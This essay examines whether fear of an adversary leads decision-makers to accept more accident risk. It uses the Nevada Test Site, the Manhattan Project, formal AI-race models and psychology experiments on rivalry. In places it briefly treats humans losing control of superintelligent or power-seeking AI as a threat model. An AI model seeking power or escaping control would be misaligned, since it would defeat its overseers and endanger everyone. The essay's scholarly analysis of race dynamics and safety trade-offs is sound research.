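# Does Fear of an Adversary Raise the Accident Risk That Decision-Makers Accept?

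## What the question means and how it could be answered

Anyone who runs a dangerous programme, whether at a nuclear weapons laboratory, a space agency or a company building advanced AI, has to decide how much accident risk to accept. Caution takes time, and when a hostile rival is working on the same thing, losing time can seem dangerous too. Scholars disagree about whether leaders who fear a rival knowingly accept more accident risk, whether they have good reasons to, and whether the rival is really the cause.

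The United States made such a choice when it created the Nevada Test Site, where it exploded nuclear weapons from 1951. In March 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American weapons programme, concluded that a test site inside the country was "not desirable" except in "a national emergency", as Fehner and Gosling recount in *Origins of the Nevada Test Site* (2000), a history for the US Department of Energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, and in June 1950 North Korea invaded the South. Less than three weeks later the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, told the Department of Defense that a national emergency was now "at least, possible" and asked for help finding a site. President Truman approved the Nevada site on 18 December 1950. In the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1950), officials cited the "urgent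 requirements" of weapons development and hoped to start within two or three months. They conceded that safety questions about the largest explosions were "not satisfactorily answered at present", and planned to hold those explosions at remote sites.

Some people expect AI to bring a harsher version of this choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk" of humans losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Whether officials behave this way is a question of fact, but several of its terms need defining first.

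### The parts of the question

Perceived threat means what decision-makers believe a rival can and will do to them, whether or not the belief is true. Their choices depend on that belief, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of when states would race and when they would pause. The belief can differ greatly from reality. In September 1961, American intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of the Soviet intercontinental missile force, to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They said that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of much greater strength. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and kept to an estimate of about 50, so two officials in Washington could perceive very different threats from the same Soviet Union.

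An adversary is a rival, such as a hostile state, whose success people fear as a danger to their security. A commercial competitor threatens money or standing instead. Either can make a manager hurry, and the two motives are easy to confuse. For example, an AI company might shorten a safety test because of a domestic competitor but justify it by citing a foreign government. If fear of an adversary has an effect of its own, decision-makers should accept more accident risk when facing an adversary than when facing a commercial competitor who is equally close behind.

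Accident risk is the chance and size of unintended harm from one's own programme. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI race: the rival may get ahead, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the technology. Only the loss of control is an accident risk. Nuclear test fallout on a Nevada ranch also counts because nobody wanted it there, even though the explosion was deliberate. Dropping the bomb on a city does not count because the harm is intended.

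Decision-makers accept a risk only if they know of it, at least roughly, and go ahead. The decision to test in Nevada meets this standard, though more clearly for some of the people involved than for others. In August 1950 a panel that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller judged that nobody off the site was likely to be hurt, but that some residents might receive, in words that Fehner and Gosling quote, "a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe". The memorandum that Truman approved four months later contained no such warning, only the assurance that some of the most urgent tests could stay "well within acceptable limits". The President may therefore have accepted a smaller risk than the panel did. If subordinates hide a hazard altogether, or nobody yet understands it, an accident is evidence of secrecy or ignorance and reveals little about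 how much risk the decision-makers were willing to run.

The people who decide are often not the people exposed. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, the U.S. Congress acknowledged that the government had "involuntarily subjected" people downwind of the Nevada tests to a higher risk of injury and disease for the sake of national security. Awards under the Act, which also covers uranium workers and people exposed to radioactive waste, have passed $3.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). A leader who lives far from the fallout may accept a risk for others that he would refuse for his own family, whether or not he faces a rival.

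### How much risk a threat can justify

Suppose that going faster adds Δp to the probability of an accident, and that the accident would mean a loss of D. Suppose that it also lowers the probability of the rival winning by Δq, and that the rival's victory would mean a loss of L. Speed then costs Δp × D in expected losses and saves Δq × L. A decider who weighs expected losses will go faster as long as the saving at least covers the cost:

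Δp ≤ Δq × L / D

The right-hand side is the decision-maker's risk threshold, the highest added accident probability at which he or she will still proceed. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a similar rule for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. It gives the probability of disease at which a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat, given the treatment's benefits and risks.

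Suppose haste cuts the rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so Δq is 0.2. If defeat would be a tenth as bad as the accident, the threshold is 0.2 × 1/10, or 2%. If defeat would be half as bad, the threshold is 10%. The threshold is higher in the second case only because the decision-maker considers losing worse, since the hazard is the same in both.

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on the ratio L/D, known as enmity in mathematical models of races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) allows values from 0 to 1, where 0.4 means that a firm regards another firm's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. The model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat and disaster as equally bad. The paper acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction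 by AIs. Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall, implies a ratio above 1. At a ratio of 0.1, a double-digit risk of disaster is almost impossible to justify, because even haste that turned certain defeat into certain victory would warrant a risk of at most 10%.

The formula also separates a changed belief from a changed attitude. News that the rival is close may raise Δq, because speed now makes more difference to who wins. News of how the rival treats the people it defeats may raise L. Either change raises the threshold, and a decision-maker who then accepts more risk is applying the same rule to new beliefs, which may be wrong. An attitude has changed when the decision-maker accepts more risk than those beliefs warrant. For example, someone who still puts Δq at 0.2 and L at a tenth of D, yet approves a 6% risk, is accepting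 three times the threshold of 2%.

Psychologists make much the same distinction. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) treats a preference for a risky option as a weighted sum of its expected benefit and its perceived risk, and defines a person's attitude as the weight on perceived risk. The paper reports a survey of American undergraduates about activities such as bungee jumping and cheating in exams. Differences in risk-taking between men and women, and between areas of life, were associated much more with how risky or rewarding the activities seemed than with attitude. The paper also cites research in which entrepreneurs had no special liking for risk but were more optimistic about the odds. Students answering a questionnaire are in a very different position from a president choosing a test site, but the finding is a reason to check whether a decision-maker's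 beliefs changed before concluding that the decision was reckless.

Fear of a rival may lower a decision-maker's estimate of Δp, the accident probability itself. Such a change in belief is suspect because a rival's progress is rarely evidence that one's own machine is safe.

Δp covers only the accident probability that one's own haste adds, which matters when a disaster would strike everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses such a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. The catastrophe enters each player's payoff identically and cancels out, so its size has no bearing on whether to wait. If the rival would run the same 10% risk a month later, holding back removes none of it, so Δp is close to zero and the threshold formula does not rule out going ahead. The belief that the rival would go ahead regardless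 is convenient for anyone who wants to press on, and it also needs to be checked.

Measurement is a harder problem. Scholars who call a state risk-averse usually borrow the economists' definition, in which each further unit of a good adds less value than the one before. That definition works only for goals that can be measured in equal units, as money can. Most goals in international politics can't be, and O'Neill, in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998), concludes that many statements in the field are formally meaningless. The threshold is less demanding because it depends only on how bad two outcomes are relative to each other, but outsiders can seldom find even that in the archives. The Nevada memorandum contains no probability of harm and no estimate of the consequences of delay. A historian can establish that officials accepted a risk, but will struggle to show that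 they accepted too much by their own standards.

### Comparisons that could answer it

Because the numbers are missing, most of the evidence has to come from comparisons. The most natural comparison is of the same actor before and after a threat rises. The Atomic Energy Commission turned down a continental test site in early 1949 and accepted one in late 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the Korean War had begun. Part of that change, though, came from a better site. A Navy meteorologist had already advised that continental tests would harm nobody if run properly, but the site under discussion in 1949 was on the Carolina coast, and the Commission's acting chairman worried about moving the inhabitants and controlling the shipping. Nevada offered empty land that the government already controlled.

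The Korean War frightened people, but it also tied up ships and aircraft that the Commission needed for its Pacific tests. IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books*, a compilation by critics of the weapons programme, draws on the Commission's own papers to argue that logistical convenience "loomed large" in the choice of Nevada. Wars tend to change budgets, secrecy and deadlines together, and any of these can raise accepted risk without making anyone more willing to gamble. Timing sometimes helps to separate these explanations. By mid-September 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided that they could spare the transport for the Pacific tests, but the Commission kept pressing for a domestic site. The immediate shortage therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although fear of another shortage may be a good part of it.

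Comparing different actors who face the same hazard at the same time avoids the problem with dates. If the officials who feared the Soviet Union most were also the most willing to tolerate fallout, that would be evidence that fear raised the risk they accepted. But people who disagree about a threat usually differ in other ways. An air force that wants more missiles has an interest in high estimates of the enemy's missile force, and wanting more missiles may also make it more willing to run risks in building them.

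The threat-removal test checks whether accepted risk falls once the threat has gone or has proved false. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls that he asked to leave when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned the attempt. Hardly anyone else left, and according to the CERN Courier, few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned whether to carry on, though they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. The reason for staying that Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity. Some colleagues argued that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

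Fear of Germany may still have mattered earlier, because another enemy can take the place of the one that has gone. The war with Japan continued, and Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarking in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. A programme's staff, money and momentum can also outlast the fear that started it. A drop in accepted risk after a threat disappears is therefore good evidence that the threat had an effect, while the lack of a drop is weaker evidence that it had none. Rotblat's colleagues were also deciding whether to go on building a weapon, not how much accident risk to run in building it. Studying that second decision would require the laboratory's safety rules from before and after the news about Germany.

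All three comparisons depend on which cases become known. Investigators write long reports about explosions and crashes, but very little about gambles that succeeded or risks that a cautious manager refused. If officials accept a 2% risk on fifty occasions, they can expect about one accident, and a historian who starts from accidents will miss the other forty-nine occasions. Even a long list of Cold War disasters cannot by itself establish that rivalry made people accept more risk, because it leaves out rivals who stayed careful.

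Participants' own explanations also need care. In August 1945 ten German physicists interned at Farm Hall, an English manor, heard that the Americans had bombed Hiroshima. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995), in *Bomb Apologetics*, describe how the physicists then composed a flattering account of their failure, in which they had deliberately not built a bomb so that Hitler would not win. People who took a risk that turned out badly can likewise use fear of an enemy to justify themselves. Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are usually better evidence, but they can mislead too. For example, when Rotblat left Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed with his superior, James Chadwick, to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He published his reasons four decades later.

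## The view that a threat makes more risk a reasonable trade

People who defend taking more risk under threat start by arguing that caution is risky too. If delay could let an enemy conquer the country or impose a tyranny, refusing every accident risk could be more dangerous than accepting some.

Some historical cases make the trade look sensible. During the Second World War the American military moved from biplanes to jets within a few years. Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the war, according to earlier research cited in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical study of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). More cautious training would presumably have saved some of them, but it would also have put fewer pilots into the war. President Eisenhower made a more alarming trade when he authorised American commanders in Europe to use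 nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not stop them from responding. As Stafford and colleagues recount, he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war by accident.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case about AI in 2024. He warned that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that any treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a formula, in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone therefore loses security whenever its rival continues. But the formula has no term for accidents, so states following it predictably cut safety to the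 minimum. A fairer test would model states that fear accidents as well as their rivals.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this kind, in which several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, from 0 to 1.

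Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The laggard can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, which means a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard. Staying out is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. Undercutting the leader does not pay as long as

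s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's highest secure safety level is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues report. For a lead of 0.3 it gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the dread of losing alone moves the race from perfectly safe to probably disastrous. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's. A leader who is fairly relaxed about losing may therefore still cut safety because the team behind is desperate.

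Defenders of the trade can fairly call each team's choice rational given the other's, but both teams do worse than if they had taken every precaution. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.5 and the laggard 0.2. With full precautions on both sides, the leader would still win and both payoffs would double, to 1 and 0.4. But the laggard could then drop its safety to just under 0.7, win, and collect almost 0.7 instead of 0.4. The leader cuts its own safety to remove that temptation.

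These results depend on some strong assumptions. The higher score always wins, however small the margin. The teams choose once, without the option of waiting to learn more, and each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. Later researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, and some of the conclusions changed.

### Leaders, laggards and what they know

In the two-team case above, a closer race is always more dangerous, because a team with a small lead can give up little of it for safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can also be safer. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Once a state has mastered the technology, it can deploy it without risk.

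Suppose the two states are level and neither has mastered it yet. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so waiting carries an expected loss of e/2. Suppose that deploying a weaker version now would end the race with probability p, including a probability δ of ending it in disaster. With a disaster counted as a loss of 1, a state does better to wait as long as

e × p ≤ 2δ

If p is 10% and δ is 1%, both states can wait for the safe version as long as enmity is no higher than 0.2. Above that level, at least one of them has a good reason not to wait.

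A laggard knows less than the leader, so it must give up more safety to reach the same performance. It waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, but deploys early despite the risk if enmity is high and its technology has a decent chance of working. In that case, it would become more careful if it caught up. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would hardly sacrifice safety to catch up, while Russia might.

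They also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, the states avoid the most powerful version when each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but use it at every stage when that chance is below about 17%. Cutting the danger of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it is less likely when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would use the dangerous version anyway. All these results describe the least risky way the race could go, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

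In both of these races, each side knows where the other stands, which is seldom true of states. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge adds to the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and about 67% if both teams know both.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a state with a better score is more likely to win but not certain to. In a decisive race, a small lead nearly settles the outcome. If leads settle it completely, the leader's safety is again Δ/e. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, and both states are usually more careful. Luck also changes the effect of knowing the rival's position. Two states compete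 less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. The calming effect is stronger in less decisive races, so knowing each other's positions is safer than secrecy in those races. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness became more dangerous than secrecy once a state with a lead of 0.1 in score won about 65% of the time.

When capabilities are secret, a state that knows its capabilities are weak chooses less safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages" and the United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. The example is good evidence that an exaggerated threat sped up an arms programme, but not that anyone accepted a higher risk of accidents.

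### The number of rivals and the size of the danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which any competitor can cause a disaster, not only the winner as in the Armstrong model. Each competitor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but loosening them beyond some unknown limit triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Because the least careful competitor determines the risk, anyone more careful than that gives up a chance of winning without making anybody safer. All the competitors therefore loosen their restrictions equally, and the one who most wants to win determines how far.

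Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and that the danger grows proportionally as restrictions loosen. A developer with no rivals would then run no risk. With two developers, Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe if being 10% stronger than the rival wins 57% of the time, and a 42% chance if the same advantage wins 95% of the time.

Neither player would accept a 42% risk in exchange for certain victory. By the threshold formula, winning at these stakes could justify a risk of at most about 10%, and both players would be far better off losing for certain in a safe world. They reach 42% through a series of defensible decisions, because each player only ever weighs a little more risk against a slightly better chance of winning, on top of a danger that the other is creating anyway.

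In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly conclude that AI companies race when there are enough of them in the market, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

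Researchers disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that they usually do. In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two rivals. Five would face risks of roughly 4% and 32% at the same stakes, compared with 7% and 42% for two, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. In the later model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms raise the risk because they shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. The effect evidently depends on what safety requires. Extra rivals can reduce the risk if safety means tighter restrictions on a technology, but they increase it if safety uses up scarce money and staff.

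None of these models requires an enemy. In Polborn's formula, a large prize has exactly the same effect as a hated rival, and the players in the 2026 model are companies. Although the mathematics can show why fear of an adversary would raise accepted risk, it can't establish that fear was the cause in any particular case, since greed would produce the same behaviour.

A higher risk of disaster can lead rivals to race less. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Unlike the players in the one-shot models, these firms can watch each other and respond. The risk to both depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on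 what each firm expects of the other. If it is high, racing at every stage is no longer in the firms' interest, and restraint can hold. The leading firm then does better to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### Whether the premises hold

A defender of the trade has to believe, first, that the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American decision to cut safety would provide little protection now and might provoke the race it was meant to win. It is difficult to check whether a rival is racing, because AI capabilities cannot be counted as missiles can. Defenders prefer to assume the worst because officials who wait for proof may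 get it too late. But assuming the worst could also lead both sides to cut safety over a race that neither had planned.

For the trade to be reasonable, haste must also change who wins, and the victory must last. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of an early lead in AGI. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, while in the other the leader may be able to keep it permanently. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar disagreement about military power. The political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a state with superintelligence, while others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A rival's two-year victory is much less frightening than a permanent one, so preventing it justifies much less risk.

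The trade also requires that the winner be able to control what it has built. Teams in the Armstrong model can make their AI completely safe by going slowly, and Stafford's states eventually master their technology. Nobody knows whether either is true of superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. In the Armstrong model, winning instead of the rival is worth s × e. If even careful developers would succeed only half the time, both that value and the reason to hurry fall by half.

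Finally, the accident must not destroy what the country is trying to defend. Plane crashes in wartime training killed thousands of people, but the United States survived, so an American could grieve for the dead and still think the training worthwhile. Losing control of superintelligence might leave nothing to defend. The models allow for this by treating a disaster as at least as bad as defeat, and even then a small risk can be worth taking. Polborn compares this to dangerous work, where people accept a slightly higher chance of death for better pay, though they would not accept certain death for any amount of money. The comparison is fair for small risks, but workers choose for themselves, while a government racing to build superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, including the rival's citizens.

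### Whether racing defeats itself

Some critics argue that the premises undermine one another, because the power that would make superintelligence worth racing for would also make the race dangerous. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack before the leading state finished. A system able to overpower a nuclear-armed state could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever commanded it could escape the courts, elections and rival institutions that make a democracy worth defending. These dangers shrink if the technology turns out to be weaker, but then there is also less reason to hurry.

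The danger of attack is the most uncertain part of this objection. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over apparently harmless research. But they say a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

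If the critics are right, each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and would race only because it feared the other was racing. The problem would then be one of trust, which states have more hope of solving than a conflict in which each wants to race whatever the other does. A second paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping development removes all further risk. Under that assumption, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if each can see the other stop and is nearly sure the other is rational.

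A defender can concede nearly all of this. The objection establishes that a race is worse than mutual restraint, but a government that doubts its rival's restraint has to compare racing with letting the rival race alone. Stopping would then remove only part of the accident risk and might guarantee defeat. Judging by RAND's own model of the AGI race, incentives will keep favouring acceleration. A state that can hide its progress can also build up a lead before anyone responds, and Fudenberg and Koh find that such delays in responding make restraint harder to sustain. The defender can also reject the critics' all-or-nothing picture, because AI might be powerful enough to decide a war while its makers could still control it.

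This reply justifies less than the people who use it sometimes want. In the two-team race, it supports cutting safety only as far as Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. It also makes a large lead attractive, since at an enmity of 0.6 a leader who doubled its lead from 0.3 to 0.6 could adopt complete safety. A government might therefore hurry now so that it can be careful later. But the rival can hurry too, and if the leader never uses its lead to increase safety, the plan only makes the race faster.

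The reply also assumes that no deal is available. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the deal, so it needs no outside enforcer. When the rewards of being first are high, whether it can work depends on how far apart the two sides are. A leader who calls a risk necessary should be able to explain why such a deal would fail.

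## The view that rivalry distorts judgement, and the experiments that test it

A leader who cannot explain why a risk is necessary may not have weighed it. Some psychologists think that competing with a rival leads people to take more risk than their own beliefs would justify, or to underestimate the danger.

If officials are making a reasoned trade, changing their situation would make them more careful, perhaps through a treaty or better intelligence about the rival. If rivalry distorts their judgement, a slower decision or an adviser with no stake in the contest might help even if the rival remains just as dangerous. But psychologists disagree about the direction of the distortion, and some theories predict that a threat makes people more cautious.

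### Gambling or freezing

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, often what they have now. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. For example, someone who would take a certain £500 over a coin toss for £1,000 may well risk losing £1,000 on a coin toss rather than accept a certain loss of £500. A government used to being ahead might therefore gamble to keep its lead, while one that had never led might not see the same balance of forces as a loss.

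Prospect theory predicts that people who feel they are losing will gamble even when the safer choice is better on average. In some race models, competitors who are behind also take more risk, but only as much as the odds justify.

Threat rigidity is a competing theory. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that people under threat take in less information, and that organisations under threat concentrate control in fewer hands. Both then fall back on what they have practised most. Their argument rests on a review of earlier studies, with no new data.

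The effect of rigidity on accident risk would depend on an organisation's existing habits. Under threat, an agency might stick to a habit of testing everything twice, or to a habit of always launching on schedule. Rigidity could also make accidents more likely without making anyone more willing to take risks. If leaders listen to fewer people, they may never hear an engineer's warning, and would then run a risk they had not knowingly accepted.

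George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) try to reconcile the two theories in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*. They propose that managers take risks when they fear losing resources such as money, but stick to conventional behaviour when they fear losing control of events. As evidence, they cite interviews in which managers told the researchers James March and Zur Shapira that risks were easier to justify when a firm was missing its targets. The same managers were more willing to take risks when they had enough assets to feel in control.

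A rival close to building a decisive weapon threatens both resources and control. George and colleagues expect managers who cannot tell which kind of threat they face to respond to both, with a mix of real and symbolic changes. A weapons programme might, for example, speed up its engineering while announcing stricter safety rules. But a theory that allows for boldness, caution or a mixture can explain almost any decision afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to find out what the managers feared losing before they chose. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of four decades of work on threat rigidity, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have often strayed from the theory's core arguments, and ask for clarity about which threats produce rigidity.

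### Fear and anger

"Fear" of an adversary often means a belief that it is dangerous. Fear as an emotion seems, if anything, to make people more careful. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safer options. Angry people preferred riskier options and gave optimistic estimates, closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern was the same whether people were already afraid or angry or the experimenters had induced the emotion. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference partly to anger making people feel more certain and in control than fear does.

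*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found a similar contrast when Americans had a real enemy in mind. Among 973 Americans studied after the attacks of September 11, fear raised estimates of risk and plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. If officials respond the same way, an angry official is more likely than a frightened one to underestimate the danger of his own programme.

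It is less clear what a frightened official would do. In most laboratory tasks one option is plainly safer, and a fearful person can choose it. In an arms race both options are dangerous, because going slowly risks defeat and going fast risks an accident. Fear could raise the official's estimates of both dangers, and his choice would then depend on which estimate rose more. A study of how Americans saw the threat of terrorism cannot show which would rise more, because terrorism is a danger from the enemy, not from the country's own machines.

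The findings about emotion also vary with how researchers frame the question. In an experiment reported in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw frightened or angry faces before choosing whether to gamble. When the choice was about gains, fear made them more cautious and anger made them bolder. A government that dreads defeat, however, is more likely to be thinking about losses. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite et al., 2017) describes earlier results on risky choice as contradictory and notes that they came from Western samples.

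Distance from the decision may also matter. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, people prone to fear took fewer risks when they immersed themselves in a scenario, but more when the experimenters told them to step back from it. Anger was associated with greater risk-taking in both cases. The result counts against the assumption that detachment makes people careful, which is relevant here because officials usually decide at some distance from the people who would be hurt. But the study measured how fearful people generally were, and the decisions were hypothetical.

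### Football rivals and a card game

American football gives coaches some clear choices between a safer play and a riskier one. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which nearly always works, or try a harder play for two. On fourth down, its last chance to complete a ten-yard advance, it can kick the ball or gamble on keeping possession. In *Going for It on Fourth Down*, To, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) analysed about 47,000 of these choices, drawn from records of 485,684 National Football League (NFL) plays from 2002 to 2010.

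To and colleagues identified rivalries from an NFL list, internet searches and a survey of knowledgeable fans. They estimate that teams tried for two points after 4.86% of touchdowns against ordinary opponents and 6.67% against rivals, a relative increase of 37% but fewer than two extra attempts per hundred touchdowns. Teams gambled on 12.10% of fourth downs against ordinary opponents and 12.96% against rivals, a relative increase of 7%.

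These estimates control for the score, the time left, the strength of the teams and other factors. They also control for lasting differences between teams and between seasons, and without that adjustment neither effect was statistically significant. Rivalry had no detectable effect on fourth downs when a team led by at least 14 points, which would fit the idea that people gamble when they feel insecure. But a comfortable lead made no such difference to two-point attempts.

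Taking more risks against rivals was not necessarily bad judgement by the coaches. A two-point attempt succeeded about 46% of the time, so it was worth 0.91 points on average, compared with 0.99 for the kick. A coach gives up very little by attempting two points, and coaches who are too cautious in ordinary games might even make better decisions against a rival.

The laboratory study by To and colleagues comes closer to testing judgement. They recruited 149 University of Arizona students who felt strong loyalty to their university and strong rivalry with Arizona State University, and analysed the results for 137. Each student met an opponent who was secretly working for the experimenters. The opponent wore either an Arizona State hat or one from the University of Colorado, which Arizona fans do not regard as much of a rival. Before playing, the student spent five minutes writing about the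 relationship between the two universities.

The student then turned over cards from a set of 32, earning 10 points for each of the 30 good ones. Either of the two bad cards would wipe out the points for that round, and the student could stop at any time. Whoever had more points after five rounds would win an extra dollar. The experimenters rigged four of the rounds so that a bad card appeared only near the end, which let them see how many cards each student was willing to turn over.

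Over those four rounds, students facing the Arizona State fan turned over an average of 81 cards, compared with 69 for those facing the Colorado fan. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the standards of psychology. Both groups had a competitor, the same prize and the same stated odds, so the difference came from who the competitor was.

With the odds the students were given, stopping after 10 or 11 cards gives the highest average score, about 47 points a round. Stopping at 17 cards would bring about 36 points, and stopping at 20 only about 27. Both groups went past the best stopping point, and the students facing a rival went further.

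A strong desire to beat the rival doesn't explain this well, because a player who wants to win has good reason to aim for a high score. Twenty cards would make sense for someone who expected to need an exceptional total, but the students played first and had no score to beat. They may have begun to suspect that there were fewer bad cards than they had been told, since they rarely met one, but that was equally true of both groups. This is the best evidence among these studies that a rival's identity can lead people to take more risk than serves their own goals.

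It is less certain why rivalry made the students take more risks. Their heart rates rose by about 8 beats a minute when they faced a rival and by about 3 when they did not, and students whose heart rates rose more also tended to turn over more cards. Sweating, another sign of arousal, also increased with rivalry but did not predict how many cards a student turned over. To and colleagues found that rivalry also worked through what psychologists call promotion focus, a concentration on what one might gain. But the students answered the questions about their focus after the game, so playing boldly may have put them in that frame of mind.

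### Competition without an enemy

People also take more risks in contests where nobody has a particular enemy. In tournament experiments, where prizes depend on rank, participants often gamble more when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the money, according to the summary in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The results also vary with the rules, the participants' gender and whether they have won or lost before.

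Research that To and colleagues cite found that stock-car drivers, who face real physical danger, took more risks when the gap between the winner's prize and the others' was larger. A driver who responds to a bigger prize may be reasoning well, so such studies show that competition can encourage risk-taking but provide little evidence about distorted judgement or about adversaries.

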